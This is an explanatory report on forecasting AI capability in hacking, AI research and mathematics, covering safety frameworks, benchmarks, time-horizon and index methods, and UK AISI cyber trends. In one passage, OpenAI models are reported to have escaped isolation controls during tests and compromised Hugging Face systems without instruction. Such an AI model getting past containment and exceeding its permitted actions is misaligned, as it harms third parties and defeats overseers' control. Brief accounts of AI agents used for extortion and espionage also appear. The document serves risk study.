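# Forecasts of AI capability in cyber offence, AI research and mathematics, and their use in risk planning

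## Why are hacking, AI research and mathematics watched so closely?

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. Developers and governments use such forecasts to decide how early to start work on protective measures. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the company's models had raised their success rate on a set of hacking exercises from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, expected the rate to keep rising, so it planned as though each new model could reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules label "High". By August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in testing, had reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* and paused the internal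 work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. In September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's best models are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The hacking exercises form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems released months apart. The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program or machine and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Scores on the hacking exercises rose 49 points in three months, to within 24 points of the maximum, so this benchmark is close to saturation.

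"High" is a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability at which a developer or government calls for stronger *safeguards*. A model meets OpenAI's description if it can write working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-days), or if it can give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. As safeguards, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, restrict access, and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model on his own machines.

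Ability in these fields is watched as a stand-in for harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, explains why. A developer could set its limit on risk itself, meaning the likelihood of a given amount of damage, but such estimates are still too uncertain to apply reliably. It could instead limit training computation, which is easy to count but a poor guide, because a larger training run does not always make a more dangerous model. Ability is easier to measure than risk and a closer proxy for it than computation. But the proxy is only as good as the argument connecting a given skill to actual damage, and those arguments differ a good deal in strength between hacking, AI research and mathematics.

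### Two risks and an indicator

The three do not have equal standing. Developers treat hacking and AI research as risks. Mathematics is at most a sign of something else.

In frontier safety frameworks, AI companies set out which severe risks they test for and what they will do about them. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the twelve companies name biological or chemical weapons as a threat, ten name cyber attack (an eleventh, Cohere, covers malware), six name automated AI research, and none names mathematics.

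METR's comparison dates from December 2025, and companies have since revised their documents. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its makers' intentions. Google also assesses general abilities such as reasoning and scientific understanding, which could include mathematics, but mathematics is not a domain of its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has replaced the policy in METR's table with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August. The finding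 that none of the documents lists mathematics as a separate domain is therefore firm for the twelve documents of late 2025 and for Google's 2026 framework, but less certain for other companies' newer documents.

Public bodies have drawn up similar lists. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage. A cyber attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can count. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, describes six areas of work, which include cyber, chemistry and biology, and simplified AI research,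 but not mathematics.

The criteria in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explain why mathematics is left out. The company tracks an ability when the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable (roughly, too quick or too permanent to put right afterwards). The three categories that pass in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Mathematical skill is easy to measure, but a proof harms no one until somebody does something with it, and a developer would want to track that further step.

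### How hacking skill turns into damage

In an intrusion, the attacker scouts the target, finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it, works through the network to the machines that matter, and then steals or destroys data. Someone who cannot do the hardest of these steps usually cannot carry out the attack, so a model that does that step for them can make the attack possible, not just faster. This help is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much better or faster someone does a task with AI than without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most companies' cyber thresholds centre on uplift to non-experts. The other recurrent concern is a system that runs the whole attack alone, because software can work on many targets at once and around the clock, while human operators get tired and can handle only a limited number.

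Attackers had already taken both routes by the end of 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-login gateways, harvested passwords, wrote malware that evaded detection, and composed ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. Later in the year, a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against government agencies and technology companies. Both accounts rest on investigations by Anthropic, which is also the source of the 80–90% figure. Even allowing for that, the argument that AI's hacking skill leads to harm requires very little speculation.

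AI can carry out a cyberattack without a malicious person directing it. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws on that incident in a set of proposals for defenders, who can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws and repair them. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have an advantage, a "defender's window", that may not last once offensive ability becomes widely available. Forecasts of when a given attack skill will spread are therefore unusually practical, because they also indicate how long people have to fix the flaws.

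### AI research and the timetable

AI research automation means AI systems doing the engineering and research that produce better AI systems. Most of the danger people see in it comes from faster progress rather than direct harm. If AI systems take over much of the research, the next generation of models may arrive sooner, with improvements in hacking, biology and whatever else the models do. Testing, safeguards and legislation may still take as long as they did before. METR describes the worry as capabilities growing faster than the ability to ensure oversight.

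How far to trust other forecasts of AI capability depends on the forecast for AI research, because automated research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than expected. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer sees a warning sign twelve months before its models are due to reach a dangerous threshold, and the safeguard takes six months to build. The developer has six months to spare. If automated research then doubles the pace of progress, the models reach the threshold in six months and the margin is gone, even though the warning sign came when it should have and nobody misjudged the safeguard.

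Google calls machine-learning research a cross-cutting risk factor that could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. Amazon's concern, as METR excerpts it, is the narrower one that AI could speed up the development of models that help with weapons or cyber attacks. Meta does not list AI research as a threat, but when it tests for other dangers it considers whether this ability could enhance them. The disagreement is understandable because the case for worrying about AI research depends on more assumptions than the case for worrying about hacking. Automation has to speed up progress as a whole, not just the parts of the work that weren't holding it back. Oversight also has to fall behind, which may not happen if the same systems can help with safety research.

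Google may use the pace of its own research, alongside formal tests, as evidence of the risk from AI research, because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. With hacking, a company must allow for outsiders who will work harder than its own testers to draw dangerous ability out of a model.

### What mathematics adds

Mathematics may not threaten anyone directly, but it is worth following for what it shows about a model's reasoning. A hard problem may need dozens of steps, each depending on earlier ones, and a single error can spoil the result. A model that solves many such problems can sustain a long argument, which it would also need to do in a research project or a complicated intrusion. Evaluators can test this ability with text alone, before anyone connects the model to a network or a laboratory.

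Answers are also easy to check. FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, uses answers that a computer can verify, so experts don't have to grade each new model's work.

The three fields also overlap in subject matter. Much of modern encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The widely used RSA system would fail if someone found a fast way for ordinary computers to split very large numbers into their prime factors. The Frontier Model Forum includes cryptography among the areas that capture-the-flag challenges cover. But the link between mathematics and hacking is easy to overrate. Solving a puzzle with a deliberately weak cipher is much easier than finding a new method of factoring, and the 2025 campaigns that Jackson and colleagues describe relied on harvested passwords and software vulnerabilities. AI research also uses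 a good deal of mathematics, especially optimisation and probability, though much of the daily work is programming and running experiments.

However, a high score in mathematics may reflect how easy the subject is to train on as much as any general ability. Because a computer can check the answers, developers can train a model without waiting for human graders. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and the training process reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. One would therefore expect fast progress in mathematics even if skill at less well-defined work were improving slowly.

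Most AI research is less tidy than the problems in benchmarks. METR built the benchmark RE-Bench from machine-learning problems to measure research automation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that its tasks are "clean", with good feedback and few things going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Doing well on RE-Bench therefore does not show that AI could automate the research. The same caution applies more strongly to tests made of mathematics problems, which are not AI research tasks at all. Epoch AI also notes that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect general AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks are a weak guide to it. How much benchmarks reveal about progress towards general AI is a crucial point of disagreement, for instance, between Eli Lifland, a co-author of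 the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for multi-decade timelines.

Scores on tests of mathematics, AI research and hacking have tended to move together. Epoch AI calls FrontierMath's connection to AI research "more debatable" than that of coding benchmarks, but it finds that FrontierMath scores are quite correlated with scores on RE-Bench, a test of software repair and a test of hacking. It suggests that a common underlying capability may explain this. The UK AI Security Institute cites similar evidence from METR that the length of task AI systems can complete has been growing in mathematics as well as in competitive programming and visual computer use.

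The correlation between scores is only limited evidence that mathematics gives early warning of progress in hacking and AI research, because it does not show that mathematics scores rise first. The correlation may also depend on how developers trained the models. A developer that put much more of its effort into mathematics could raise the mathematics score without raising the others, and the score alone would not be enough to tell that this had happened. A sudden advance in mathematics is a good reason to test hacking and research ability again soon, but it cannot replace those tests. A stall might be more informative than an advance, because models are so easy to train in mathematics that a lack of progress there would be some evidence of a wider slowdown.

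### Why biology calls for a different kind of evidence

More companies name biological or chemical weapons as a risk than name hacking, but trends in benchmark scores are less informative about those weapons. An AI system can carry out a cyber attack entirely in software, so a good test can resemble a real attack. Making a pathogen requires a person to do laboratory work, where cultures die, samples get contaminated and much of the skill is manual. A novice could still fail with help from a model that answers every written question correctly.

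The UK AI Security Institute gave models more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which experts, mostly people with doctorates, averaged 38%. Models overtook the experts in 2024 and have pulled further ahead since, but the size of their lead is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a model's help. So the Institute also had selected AI-written protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) checked for feasibility in a real laboratory, and it studied how well non-experts could write protocols themselves. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Only a laboratory trial can measure whether people can follow such instructions successfully. These trials need volunteers, laboratory time and months of work, so nobody can repeat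 them for every new model. They therefore produce a few separate results, whereas a hacking benchmark can show a trend across successive models.

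## How is a capability forecast made?

Most capability forecasts extend a trend in the results of successive models. The forecaster fits a curve to the results and finds the date when it reaches a level of interest. The results can be scores on one benchmark, the lengths of tasks that the models complete, or values of an index that combines many benchmarks. Forecasters who doubt that any of these measures what they care about ask people for probabilities instead. Forecasts that look furthest ahead usually combine curves with a good deal of judgement.

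### Fitting an S-curve to one benchmark

A score cannot rise above 100%, but a straight line fitted to rising scores will eventually predict scores above that limit. Scores tend to start low, climb steeply through the middle and flatten near the top, an S-shape that the logistic curve shares. The curve becomes a straight line when the forecaster converts each score into *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 90% has 2.20, and a score of 10% has −2.20.

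In an invented example, the best model on a benchmark scores 10% in month 0 and 40% in month 6. In log-odds, the score rises from −2.20 to −0.41, or about 0.30 a month. To reach 90%, the log-odds must rise by another 2.60, which takes about 8.7 months at that pace. The forecast is therefore a score of 90% shortly before month 15.

The calculation needs only dates, scores and a ceiling, and the ceiling is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose that 8% of the items are broken, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, so that a model gets no credit for solving them. The highest possible score is then 92%, and the forecaster has to divide every score by 0.92 before taking log-odds. The pace hardly changes (0.31 a month), but a score of 90% is now almost 98% of the maximum, so the log-odds have to reach 3.81. That takes about 13.3 months from month 6, four and a half months longer than before, and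 no model can ever score 95%. The scores of 10% and 40% fit both ceilings equally well.

More data help, but less than one might hope. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to the record scores on well-known benchmarks and kept the one that fit best after a penalty for extra parameters. The fitted ceiling was 94% for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it was 104%, although scores cannot exceed 100%.

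S-curves are also less reliable when scores are near the bottom or top. On a test of 100 questions, going from one right answer to two raises the log-odds by 0.70. That equals more than two months of progress in the invented example, and the extra right answer could be luck. An S-curve is most reliable when scores are in the steep middle, but by then the benchmark may be only months from saturation.

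Some benchmarks have no obvious maximum score. On METR's RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's baseline, and models can score higher. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) treated the maximum as uncertain, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. They counted 1.5 as saturation and used a logistic fit to forecast that models would reach it in 2026. Changing the maximum by 0.25 shifted that date by about half a year.

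### Measuring tasks in human time

A benchmark that saturates within a year or two is a poor basis for a five-year forecast. The time horizon gets around the ceiling by expressing ability as a length of task, which can grow without limit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's version of it. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists worked on most of the 170 tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of each task. Researchers estimated the rest. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

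P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is 50%), and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at ten-hour tasks about 35% of the time.

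The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal ln 4. The 80% horizon is therefore ln 4 / b doublings below the 50% horizon. With b = 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in their data. The 99% horizon in this example is a minute and a half. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

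Forecasters plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential curve to h itself. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. If the best model has a horizon of five hours, a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of human work, is 5.1 doublings away, or about 35 months if each doubling takes seven months. An error in the starting horizon has a limited effect on the forecast date. If the true horizon is only two and a half hours, the date moves back by one doubling time. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because an unusually easy selection of tasks raises the estimates for all models together.

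METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on some of METR's own software problems, so a horizon in maintainers' hours would be much shorter.

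The method's main weakness is its assumption that the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from the successes of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but extrapolating that growth assumes that doublings will keep arriving at a steady rate, which is harder to justify if some doublings are much easier than others.

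The estimates are also fragile for the newest models, because the test set has few tasks long enough to challenge them. When METR (2026) counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. Those few failures had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7.

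Long tasks are also expensive to time. In the expanded task set that METR (2026) started using in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. METR now marks every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

Other researchers have applied the method to hacking and mathematics. Sean Peters's 2025 study of hacking used a single attempt per task and human times that relied heavily on AI assistance, and all of its longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used an online collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave closely matching rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. This agreement supports the rankings, but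 it also shows that the logistic curve is a convenience and does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down.

### Going through a capability index

A time horizon requires people to sit down and do the tasks. A capability index uses scores that already exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

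where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need never have taken the same test, provided that other models and tests connect them. Since adding the same amount to every C and D would change nothing, the scale needs an anchor, and Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

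The fit does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A forecaster can extend that line and convert the result back into a score. For example, if a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 2, and the best model has a capability of 2.6, the formula gives a score of 31% now and 57% in a year. A score of 90% requires a capability of 4.1, which the best models would reach in 2.7 years at the central rate, or in 2.2 to 3.3 years at the ends of the interval.

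A forecaster can use training computation instead of the date. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms add about 0.30 units a year even if computation stays fixed, and that quadrupling computation adds another 0.23. A developer that did both in a year would gain 0.53 units, close to the historical trend. If computation stopped growing, 90% in the invented example would be five years away instead of 2.7. But the estimates come from three families of Meta's Llama models, and the gain from algorithms could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

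An obvious weakness of the index is that it reduces ability to one number. Claude models did better than their index values implied on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If a developer trained a model intensively for hacking, a forecast based on general capability would give too late a date for its hacking ability. Difficulty is also hard to estimate for the newest benchmarks, where almost every score is near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would also make the forecast dates too late. Finally, a line through past index values cannot anticipate a new way of training. Fitted to the data up to September 2024, just before reasoning models spread, it would have slightly underestimated the following year's values.

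An earlier study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), tested how much it helps to forecast a benchmark score through an index of general capability. It compared six methods, each of which started from either release date or training computation and predicted the score directly or through one of two indices. One index was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. The study backtested each method on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting it to older models and using it to predict newer ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the best models, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large errors.

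| Route to the benchmark score | Error from release date (percentage points) | Error from training computation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using an intermediate measure made forecasts more accurate when they started from the date. When they started from computation, using PC-1 as the measure made them more accurate, but using Elo made them considerably less accurate. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are a poor guide to how far off a two-year forecast might be.

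Pimpale and colleagues then used date and Elo, because almost every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the scores needed for PC-1. In early 2025 they forecast that models would reach 90% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They forecast expert level on RE-Bench for December 2026 too, but with a wider interval, from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that the method might be too conservative because it did not account for gains from models using more computation while they answer.

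### Asking people for probabilities

For some important events, such as the arrival of the first AI system able to replace a company's best programmers, forecasters have no long series of measurements to extend. They instead ask for judgements from experts in the field or from *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Judgements also come from prediction platforms, websites where anyone can enter a probability and revise it as news comes in.

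A forecasting question should be worded so that people who agree on the facts will also agree on the answer. "Will AI be good at hacking by 2028?" doesn't meet this standard, because people can disagree about what counts as good. A better question would ask whether, by December 31, 2027, a publicly released model will score at least 90% on a named version of a named benchmark, within a stated token budget, according to the benchmark's maintainers. It would also say what happens if the maintainers withdraw the benchmark. At the deadline, whoever runs the question checks the named source and resolves the question as yes or no. A question this precise may miss what people wanted to know, since a model can score 90% on a benchmark without being much use to a real attacker.

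Once a question resolves, the organisers can score the answers. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 20% gets 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The rule rewards honesty, because people get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. The organisers can also use past scores to decide how much weight to give each person's later answers.

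Organisers can combine several forecasts by taking the median, the ordinary average, or the geometric mean of the odds. If five people give 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the median is 20%, the average is 31%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 25%. The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, which limits the influence of unfounded forecasts but also that of a forecaster who may know something the others don't. Some organisers let participants read each other's reasons and revise their answers before combining them. In a prediction market, trading combines the forecasts. If a contract that pays one dollar when the event occurs sells for 25 cents, the market's probability is roughly 25%, though a price set by only a few traders means little.

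Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast shows how much judgement a long-range estimate can involve. They estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company could use 5% of its computation to run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no major disruption of supply.

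In one of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic started from the saturation of RE-Bench and divided the remaining distance into seven gaps. They estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. One of the gaps is learning to work without ready-made tests and feedback. Lifland's 80% interval for it ran from 0.8 to 45 months and Jurkovic's from 0.5 to 18. They turned most of these intervals into lognormal distributions, whose median is the geometric mean of the endpoints: 6 months for Lifland and 3 for Jurkovic. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated about 18 months for the same gap. A simulation then drew a value for every gap, added the values up, and allowed for AI speeding up the research. It gave median arrival dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After weighing other influences such as geopolitics, the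 forecasters settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

People who had looked at the same evidence disagreed sixfold about a single gap, which shows how little the evidence constrained their estimates. The simulation makes the assumptions explicit and consistent with each other, but it cannot make them more accurate. It can also introduce errors. A programming mistake exaggerated the intermediate speed-ups and shifted the model's median by about nine months. Scoring rules are of limited help because nobody can score a forecast about 2033 until then. According to a note added to the page in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

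### How the choices move the date

A time-horizon forecast can depend more on where the trend starts than on all the uncertainty in the measurements. Kwa and colleagues' data from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a horizon of one working month around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. With the 2024–2025 data alone, half of the probability fell in 2027 or even late 2026. The recent trend may better reflect how developers now train models, but it was based on only seven models. Lifland and Jurkovic considered doubling times of 7 months for the long period, 3.5 months from 2024 on, and 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified, and chose 4.5 months as a compromise. In the earlier example of a five-hour horizon that has to grow to 167 hours, doubling times of 7, 3.5, 2.5 and 4.5 months put the date about 35, 18, 13 and 23 months away, respectively.

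New models can also change the estimate. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of 8 months for hacking tasks. New releases over the next few months reduced the estimate to 4.7 months as of February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any one model moved the newer figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. AISI describes its curve as a summary of past results, not a prediction. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, found that the trend remained whichever model was left out, although without GPT-3.5 the doubling time was much longer and far less certain. The doubling time was also longer when only tasks with measured human times were used.

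Changing the test can change the measured pace of AI progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original task set and the enlarged one. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the new set (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Progress measured as a doubling every seven months on the old set would be measured as one every 5.8 months on the new set, even though no model had improved faster. Costa concludes that a forecast that gives a date is a claim about one version of a measurement system.

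The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its steepest point, so under this fit the horizon could double only once more. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which suggests a ceiling below five hours. Within weeks of the paper, METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, measured on the enlarged task set, which it later corrected to about 12 hours. This showed that the fitted curve was wrong, but an S-curve with a later steepest point would still fit. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve is so close to an exponential that small differences in the data produce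 very different ceilings. The second reason is an equally strong argument against ruling out a slowdown. Ge and colleagues say that their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

Growth could also speed up. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to one that shrinks by 10% with every doubling, and 10% to one that grows by 10%. Starting from a doubling time of seven months, the 167-hour horizon is about 35 months away if the doubling time stays constant, 29 if it shrinks and 43 if it grows. These differences are modest, but they become much larger at longer horizons. In the shrinking case, any number of doublings takes at most 70 months in total, so the model reaches every horizon, even a century of human work, in under six years.

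## How fast is AI improving at cyber attack?

By February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. The strongest models that spring exceeded both trends. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network, which it had not expected any model released in 2026 to do.

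These results come from two kinds of test. In one, a model works through a suite of separate tasks, and AISI converts its success rates into a time horizon. In the other, the model has to carry out a whole attack on a *cyber range*, which is a simulated computer network. The task suite is better for tracking a trend, but attacking a range is more like a real intrusion.

### AISI's task suite

The suite consists of self-contained capture-the-flag challenges. Some involve web applications, and others require reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours.

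AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This *token budget* limits the computation a model can use on each attempt. It keeps results comparable across models but makes them look weaker than they are. Within this budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

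According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that calls for up to ten years' experience.

AISI calculates its doubling times using only the models that were the best when they were released. The 4.7-month figure covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The figure is based on only a few models, and the November estimate was based on even fewer.

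Other measurements give similar rates. Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten experts, found that time horizons for hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 for METR's broader set of software tasks. Both are within about a month of AISI's figure of 4.7 months, so that figure is unlikely to result from AISI's choice of tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence about future rates, because AISI and METR tested many of the same models, and a change in how companies train models could change all the rates at once.

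### From 16 minutes to eight hours

Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 wanted to know when models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, a full working day. Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings, so the answer depends on the doubling time.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time (months) | Months from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 39 |
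| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 28 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 23 |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 | 21 |

Counting from September 2025, AISI's older estimate gives a date of late December 2028, and its newer one gives August 2027. Three months of additional data account for the entire 16-month difference.

Models were solving tasks of this length much sooner. In the spring of 2026, about seven months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected organisations. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token budget. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

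The calculation starts from a single model, Sonnet 4.5, which may have been better or worse at hacking than the trend for its date, but that would have a limited effect on the forecast. Sonnet 4.5's horizon would have had to be nearly three hours to account for the whole gap between 23 months and seven months.

A more serious problem is that there were only six long tasks. If they were a random selection of hacking jobs of that length, a model able to do 60% of such jobs would still solve all six about one time in twenty, and a model able to do 80% would solve them all about one time in four. AISI also has only a few human timings for these tasks, so some may take people less time than it estimates. The results show that the models could do some day-long jobs reliably, but they don't establish an 80% horizon of eight hours.

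AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It could no longer judge this well with its task suite. Both models succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could not determine where their success would start to fall, and the upper ends of its error ranges became very large.

### What a larger token budget changes

A model working on a difficult target tries something, looks at the result and tries again, using tokens each round. If it uses up its token budget before succeeding, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the model was making progress.

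Until late 2025, extra tokens mainly added to the cost, because most models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking ability of AI models, tested whether this was still true in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the model's work. Older models gained from the larger budgets, but the newest ones, from November 2025, gained more and were still improving at the upper end. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

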